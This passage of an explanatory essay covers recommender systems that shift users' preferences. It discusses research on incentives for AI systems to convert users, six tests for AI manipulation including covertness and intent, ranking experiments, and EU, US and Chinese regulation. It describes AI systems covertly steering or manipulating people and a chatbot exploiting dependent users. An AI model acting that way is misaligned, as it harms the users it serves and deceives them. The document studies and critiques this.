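A recommender that maximises clicks over a long horizon counts rewards as in the top row, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is closer to the bottom row, since people judge an answer after reading it, but both approaches give a system an incentive to convert Bob.

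Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe influence that looks desirable, which complicates siding with the original Bob. Suppose the videos are Spanish lessons, which a beginner finds tedious and later comes to love. As with Bob, the beginner objects and the later self approves. Satisfaction after the change doesn't show whether the change was good, because successful manipulation and successful teaching both produce it.

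Always deferring to the original self doesn't work either. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he began to have doubts. The paper adapts another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who dislikes being one.

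The paper compares eight ways to decide whose judgment counts and finds a weakness in each. Besides the three in the table, they are:

- **Judge by the tastes the user would have had without the system**, as the 2022 penalty on preference shifts did in part. The system then can't help people improve on where they were already heading.
- **Forbid any departure from those tastes.** This often leaves the system with nothing useful to do.
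- **Count only the next reaction.** Clickbait then does well, because users lose trust in the feed only later.
- **Choose one state of mind as the correct one.** Somebody has to make that choice and defend it.
- **Act only if every state of mind the user could reach prefers the result to inaction.** A single hostile one is enough for a veto.

In Bob's case, the last rule permits only inaction. But it would allow a music recommendation that the listener welcomed beforehand and enjoyed afterwards, provided no other self she could become would object. Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best outcome can avoid these problems. They take some comfort in the fact that people help one another in acceptable ways without such a definition.

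### Sour grapes and changing selves

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available. A person's contentment is then weak evidence of a good life, since they may have stopped wanting what they couldn't have. Someone whose feed never shows long documentaries could likewise stop missing them. In the fable nobody put the grapes out of reach, but a platform's owner decides what is within reach of its users.

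Donald Bruckner argued in a 2009 defence of adaptive preferences that many of them are perfectly rational, and that we can identify these by the person's own appraisal of the preference. Someone who gave up on becoming a dancer and came to love teaching can approve of the change while knowing exactly how it happened. This test works for the listener with a new favourite album, who could learn how the recommender works and like the album just as much. It works less well for Bob, because the feed may have changed his appraisal too, and as a conspiracy theorist he would be grateful to whoever had shown him what he believes is the truth.

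Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future selves when making a decision. If the original Bob and the later Bob count equally, their verdicts of −300 and +300 cancel out. So the answer depends entirely on the weights, which click data cannot determine.

Franklin and colleagues argue that people also have preferences about how their preferences form. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste by studying or practising, but object to acquiring the same taste through a technique they never noticed. This shifts attention from the new preference to the method that produced it, and most definitions of manipulation are also mainly about the method.

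### Six tests for manipulation

Manipulation by AI systems has no agreed definition, although the EU's AI Act restricts some manipulative techniques. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) organise the existing proposals around incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They also discuss the bypassing of reason and departure from a baseline.

A system has an **incentive** to change people if doing so raises its reward. This incentive does not by itself make the system manipulative. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises, for example, would be useless without an incentive to change what pupils believe. A language model can also manipulate people without such an incentive, by imitating manipulative text in its training data.

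**Intent** separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll, Chan and colleagues count a system as intending an effect if its behaviour makes sense as planning towards that effect. One proposed check, similar to Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for tampering, is whether the system would act differently if its actions stopped having the effect. Some philosophers require less of human manipulators, who need only have an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it.

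**Covertness** means that people don't realise how a system is trying to change them. For Carroll, Chan and colleagues, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the system covertly steers someone towards an objective it hides from them. Because few people understand how any recommender works, the broader definition could make almost every feed covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against relying on it in every case.

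Assessing harm means comparing how people fared with how they would have fared without the influence. For political opinions, this requires judging which opinions are harmful, and people disagree about that. Influence can also benefit someone and still be manipulative, as critics say of some well-meant nudges.

Influence **bypasses reason** if it works without engaging a person's judgment. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking arguably do this, but few people object to them. Conversely, a speaker can manipulate someone with true information, such as by listing recent plane crashes to keep a nervous traveller off a flight.

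Finally, an observer can measure how far people's preferences end up from a **baseline**, such as what they would have wanted without the system. If every significant departure counted as manipulation, a news feed that changed what its readers wanted by keeping them well informed would count too.

The table applies the tests to three cases.

| Test | A music service widens a listener's taste | A feed raises anger because anger keeps people scrolling | An owner secretly promotes a favoured party |
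|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if new tastes lead to more listening | Yes | The owner has one, though the software may not |
| Intent | Yes, if the designers chose this goal | Doubtful, if the software only predicts reactions | Yes |
| Covertness | Low, since listeners expect suggestions | Partial, since users know the platform wants attention but not that it favours anger | High |
| Harm | Unlikely | Likely | Disputed |
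| Bypassing reason | Partly, but taste in music rarely rests on argument | Often | Depends on the posts, though users reason from a biased selection |
| Departure from a baseline | Large, if the service works | Yes, compared with a chronological feed | Yes, compared with the same feed without the boost |

The music service can meet the criteria of incentive, intent and departure from a baseline, yet hardly anyone would object to it, so those three together are not enough for manipulation. The service is acceptable because listeners know it is suggesting music, mostly want it to, and are no worse off.

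Lankireddy and colleagues contrast their example of a listener's new album with a platform that recommends hate speech because people react to it. Intent is the hardest test to apply to such a platform. Software that has learned that angry posts get more replies may contain no plan to influence anyone's state of mind, and it can provoke reactions people were already prone to without changing what they want. But an owner who learns of the effect and leaves the software's reward unchanged is at least reckless. Facebook's delay in dropping the "angry" emoji from its reward is a possible example. Whether recommending hate speech counts as manipulation also matters less, since the harm is reason enough to change the ranking.

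In the party example, the owner's clear intent and secrecy are enough to call it manipulation, whichever party benefits, even though people will disagree about the harm according to their politics. Proving manipulation from outside the platform is much harder. Milli and colleagues found that Elon Musk's account was by far the most amplified in their audit, which began the weekend of the Super Bowl post that reportedly led to a special boost for him. But his posts also drew a great many reactions, so ordinary engagement ranking would have raised them too.

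### If all curation shapes taste

Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that almost any AI system people use will influence them, and that many such systems are valuable because of that influence. Newspaper editors, librarians and radio DJs shaped taste long before recommenders did. Even a chronological feed favours people who post often. If every feed influences its users' tastes, it is more useful to ask who may influence them and how openly than to ask whether a particular feed does.

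This view helps explain why many people who accept a newspaper's endorsement of a party would object if their feed secretly favoured one. The newspaper's readers know where it stands, all see the same pages and can buy another paper. A user of a personalised feed can't easily find out what other people see, and leaving the platform may mean losing touch with friends.

But being open about influence doesn't always make it acceptable or harmless. In the experiments with slanted writing assistants, warning people about possible bias didn't stop their opinions from shifting. A notice that a platform favours one party would help users decide whether to leave, but it might do little to protect those who keep using it.

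Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that platforms give users more say by asking them in advance how they would like to be influenced, for example how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. This would distinguish Bob from the student of Spanish. The student may find every early lesson tedious and still want to become a Spanish speaker, while the original Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. The scores in the 2024 model can't capture this difference because they apply to the system's actions, not to the change in the person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

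Asking users twice does not fully settle which preferences should count. A company that earns money from attention has little incentive to honour a user's wish to spend less time on its platform, and some users want things that no platform should provide. Users may also choose feeds that are bad for other people. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the ranking removed many attacks on the user's own side but left attacks on the other side in place.

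## What weakens the loop, and at what cost?

A feed that gives people what they say they want can still be full of attacks on people they dislike. One remedy is to change the reward so that a post ranks higher when readers who usually disagree with each other value it. Other remedies keep the platform's reward but correct the data the recommender learns from, let users instruct the recommender or get their feed from another provider, or place legal duties on the platform's owner.

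### Rewarding agreement across a divide

Researchers call the first idea bridging-based ranking. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing readers. Post A pleases 90% of the left and 10% of the right, while post B pleases 45% of each. A has higher overall approval, 50% to 45%. A bridging rule could instead multiply the two groups' approval rates, which gives A 0.09 and B about 0.20, so B ranks first.

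X uses a version of this to choose which Community Notes, short corrections by volunteers, appear under posts. In the method's original published form, software models each volunteer's rating of a note as

rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user × f_note.

Here μ is the average rating and i_user is how generous the rater tends to be. The two f's place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from the ratings without anyone being labeled left or right. The last term accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint. The remaining approval is i_note, and X shows the note only if i_note is high enough. A note that only one side likes gets a strong f_note and a low i_note.

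Even when it works as intended, a bridging rule can rank accurate posts low. For example, an accurate post about a scandal in one party may please only the other party's supporters.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension sent the posts at the top of each feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add items before the user saw them. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings. Three of the alternatives had won a competition judged by academics. The research team chose the other two, which moved "bridging" posts up. Both used text classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the study.

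The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
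| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied leanings, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Stray and colleagues equate this with about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization.

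The effect is small enough that it could be due to chance. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. The estimates for all five rankings pointed towards less polarization, which is somewhat reassuring. But the researchers compared all five with the same control group, so an unusual control group would have shifted every estimate in the same direction.

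The experiment is also weaker evidence for bridging than its summary suggests. Diverse Approval, the method closest to the original idea, had no significant effect on polarization, and Add News isn't a bridging method. The study was too small to rank the five methods reliably, but it supports the broader claim that changing the mix of posts can slightly reduce hostility between parties.

Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could reduce polarization without losing engagement. This is plausible for X, although Diverse Approval reduced time there, and desktop time is not the same as advertising income.

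Users' scores on an index of positive experiences on social media also fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). The added posts may have pushed out ones that users valued more. The ranking that combined bridging with less toxic content didn't significantly worsen people's experiences, which makes it the most attractive of the five. Across all five, the study found no effect on well-being, support for partisan violence or empathy with the other side. It also found no effect on knowledge of the news, even from the ranking that added news.

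The sample limits how far the results apply. The study accepted only people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop computer, and 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the final survey, though dropout didn't differ between the groups. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, which probably diluted the effect. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, because creators would then adapt. The experiments on outrage and likes make that plausible, but only a platform's owner can test it. Penalties on preference shift also depend on the owner, who decides whether to add them to the reward.

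### Correcting the record of reactions

A recommender can make better use of the reactions it already has by accounting for who was shown each item. Suppose a platform has 200 users, half of them baking fans. The feed shows a baking video to 90 of the fans, who click 54 times, and to 10 of the others, who click once. Dividing clicks by displays gives 55%, which overstates the video's appeal to users as a whole because most of the people who saw it were fans.

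The standard correction divides each click by the chance that this user would see the video:

estimated click rate = (1/N) Σ (click / chance of display).

The fans had a 90% chance, so their 54 clicks count as 54/0.9 = 60. The others had a 10% chance, so their single click counts as 1/0.1 = 10. The total is 70 clicks from 200 people, or 35%. This is correct, since fans click 60% of the time and the others 10%.

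The correction becomes unreliable when the chance of display is tiny. If the feed had shown the video to only one of the 100 non-fans, a click from that person would have counted as 100. The estimate would have been 30% nine times out of ten and 80% the rest of the time. Neither figure is correct, although over many trials they average out to the correct one. If the feed had never shown the video to non-fans, there would have been no clicks from them to reweight.

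Random exploration prevents this by giving every item some chance of appearing, so nothing can vanish from the record completely. Reference data do roughly the same in self-consuming training. But with random exploration, users react to fewer items and have to scroll past more that don't interest them. If the item with the best prediction gets a reaction 5% of the time and a random item gets one 1% of the time, giving one slot in twenty to random items reduces total reactions by 4%.

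There is decent evidence that reweighting improves predictions. In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Tobias Schnabel and co-authors trained recommenders on people's ratings of songs they had chosen to rate, then tested them on ratings of randomly selected songs. The reweighted version predicted these more accurately than the ordinary one. But accurate predictions don't guarantee a varied feed, since one topic can still dominate. They also don't undo a preference shift, because the corrected rate reflects what people want now, regardless of why they want it. The owner still chooses the reward and how much to explore.

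### Telling the feed what to show

Platforms have recently made it much easier for users to give instructions. Recommenders store interests as lists of numbers that users can't interpret. According to a post apparently written by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, and reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, language models can now describe clusters of similar posts in ordinary words. Users can then see the interests the system has inferred and correct them.

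| Control | What users can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's Your Algorithm | Edit a list of inferred topics, or describe what they want in their own words | Meta combines instructions with its other signals |
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | Edit inferred topics for Reels, Explore and the main feed | The starting list comes from past activity |
| Instagram's reset | Start recommendations afresh | Later behaviour rebuilds the profile |
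| Threads' Dear Algo | Ask for more or less of something in a public post | The request lasts three days |
| TikTok's Manage Topics | Turn subjects up or down, with separate keyword filters | It doesn't remove a subject entirely |

Meta announced the Facebook controls for written requests on 13 October 2026 and said they could change recommendations within the same session (Trattner, 2026, *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*). A topic that a user adds gets extra weight only for a limited period (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). Instagram's version started as a test on Reels in October 2025 and has since spread to the rest of the app (Social Media Today, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* presents the short duration of a Threads request as an advantage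 for people following a live event, who may not want a lasting change.

Two audits of YouTube's older buttons reached very different figures for how well they work. In Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), more than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that let them reject videos. The extension sent these rejections to YouTube for some volunteers but not for a control group. Compared with the control group, "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations similar to the rejected video, and a dislike prevented 12%. "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective, preventing 43%.

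In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic, then tried to remove it from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage but barely changed the recommendations shown beside a video. In a survey of 300 American users, 44% didn't know the button existed.

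The audits counted different things, but persistence probably explains much of the gap. The automated accounts repeatedly rejected the topic and never watched it in between, while Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as usual. Both audits predate the controls in the table. Trattner proposes testing these controls over time, for example by checking whether an excluded topic comes back early.

### When instructions and clicks disagree

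People often give a recommender contradictory signals. Meta noted in 2022 that users sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind. Trattner gives the example of someone who reads about an illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness.

If a platform treats an instruction as one more signal, later clicks can cancel its effect. In the earlier example, the odds of topic A grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. Suppose the user asks for less of A, and the software cuts the odds to a fifth of their current value. If the user still clicks on A as often as before when it appears, the odds are higher after nine rounds than they were before the request. The request only delayed the growth, even though the user never changed it.

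Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should hold for a stated period, whatever the user clicks on, unless the user cancels it. Milder requests to see less could keep adapting to clicks. This division seems right because a platform can't tell from clicks whether someone who bans cycling videos and then watches every one that slips through has changed their mind or is doing what the ban was meant to prevent. A fixed period gives the earlier decision some force without making it permanent.

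Even a perfect control does nothing for people who never open the settings. Meta's controls also vary by region and device, according to its *User Control*. Removing a topic changes which posts can appear in the feed, but the platform's owner still decides how much a reply or a minute of watching counts in the ranking.

### Feeds from other suppliers

Users get more say over the reward if they can choose who ranks the posts they see. In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed that independent companies should rank content on large platforms, an arrangement it called middleware. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has allowed something like this since 2023. Outsiders can build a feed on their own servers, and users can add it to the app next to Bluesky's own.

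This works because Bluesky separates the shared rules for accounts and posts from the software that displays and ranks them. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) calls such a platform open, and calls a platform decentralised if several parties run its infrastructure. A decentralised platform can still prevent outsiders from replacing its ranking.

Openness also makes the loop easier to study. Researchers can supply their own feed and assign users to different versions of it without the company's cooperation or a browser extension. Most published experiments lack a test in which both groups finish with the same random posts, and such a test would be fairly simple to run this way. But people who choose Bluesky and then install an unusual feed may differ a lot from the average TikTok user.

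A new feed supplier may not remove the problem. It has to pay for servers, so it could sell advertising and rank by engagement, as other platforms do. If people choose feeds that flatter their own side, competition between suppliers will produce more of those feeds. Most people also stay with the feed they get first, as most participants in the X experiment had. The app's owner still picks that default, although the option to leave it should reduce the owner's performative power.

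Most large commercial platforms offer nothing comparable. A browser extension can re-rank their feeds, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, but only on a desktop and only until the company changes its website.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates feeds in three main ways. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require the same platforms to assess the risks their design creates and to take reasonable measures against them. Trattner points out that none of these articles gives users a general right to a full reset.

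Outsiders have learned less from disclosure than they might expect. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predictions such as how long a user will spend watching reels after opening one, and signals such as the time the user has spent on an author's posts over the past 84 days. It does not disclose how much each prediction counts.

A feed without profiling doesn't use personal history to rank posts, but its benefits are uncertain. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, switching to a chronological feed had mixed effects on content and no effect on political attitudes. The option also has little value if the apps keep switching it off. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of such a feed on Facebook and Instagram, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept returning people to the profiled feed.

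The European Commission has used the duty to assess risks most actively against recommenders. It announced these preliminary findings in 2026:

| Date | Platform | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations |
| July | Facebook and Instagram | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors |
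| November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos |

The November case is about the feedback loop itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how more interaction with one kind of video leads to more recommendations of it, which can be harmful if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission concluded that TikTok had neither assessed this risk adequately nor done enough to reduce it, according to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The legal question is easier to answer than the scientific one because the Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok changed what anyone wanted. Repeated exposure could harm a person whose preferences stayed the same.

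Preliminary findings carry no penalty, and the company can reply and offer changes before the Commission decides. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. For TikTok's parent, that would be about $11 billion if it reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts Meta's maximum fine at $12 billion. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists personalised recommendation among the features at issue, so the Meta case could affect ranking as well as scrolling.

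Enforcement has been slow. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the rabbit-hole finding was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, and none had yet led to far-reaching consequences for the company. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data rather than the feed.

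The DSA lets a platform's owner choose the reward, within limits. A platform can keep ranking by watch time if it deals with the risks. The Commission could still make some rewards impractical by demanding less repetition or more breaks. Its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission draws on them when it judges compliance. The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act that may cover unfair personalisation.

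The EU's AI Act goes further for a narrow set of cases. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban could apply to a chatbot that singles out dependent users, like the one in the 2% experiment. An ordinary feed is a harder case, because a regulator would have to show a manipulative technique as well as harm, and would need some evidence of what people would have decided without that technique.

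### American and Chinese rules

US states have focused on children. A 2024 California law bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on information about them or their devices unless a parent consents, with exceptions such as posts from accounts they chose to follow. Under the statute, companies must work out who is a minor from 1 January 2027. Until then, they have to act only when they know a user is a minor. New York passed a similar law the same year. The state's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the law takes effect 180 days after the rules are final.

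Both laws remove personal data from the ranking of a child's recommendations, but neither specifies what the platform's owner should reward instead. They also burden adults, because a platform can't identify children without checking adults' ages too.

Courts have to decide whether a feed is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect a platform's choices about which posts to include and how to arrange them. The Court expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California's restriction on feeds stand for the time being, but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. The appeals court held that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, so an industry group couldn't settle the question for all its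 members.

Oddly, a platform owner who deliberately favours certain opinions may have a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one whose software ranks posts by what users click. X's feed falls between these two cases, because software predicts how users will react to a post but people choose how much each kind of reaction counts.

China more directly regulates what recommenders aim for. Rules in force since March 2022 forbid designs that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They also require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations and select or delete the tags attached to their profiles. Services that could influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government. In November 2024 regulators began a campaign of several months whose targets included "information cocoons". The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined this term,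 which is close in meaning to "filter bubble", in 2006.

The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", and the government decides what those terms mean. Platform owners in China therefore have less freedom to reward whatever holds attention, but the control they lose goes largely to the state rather than to users.
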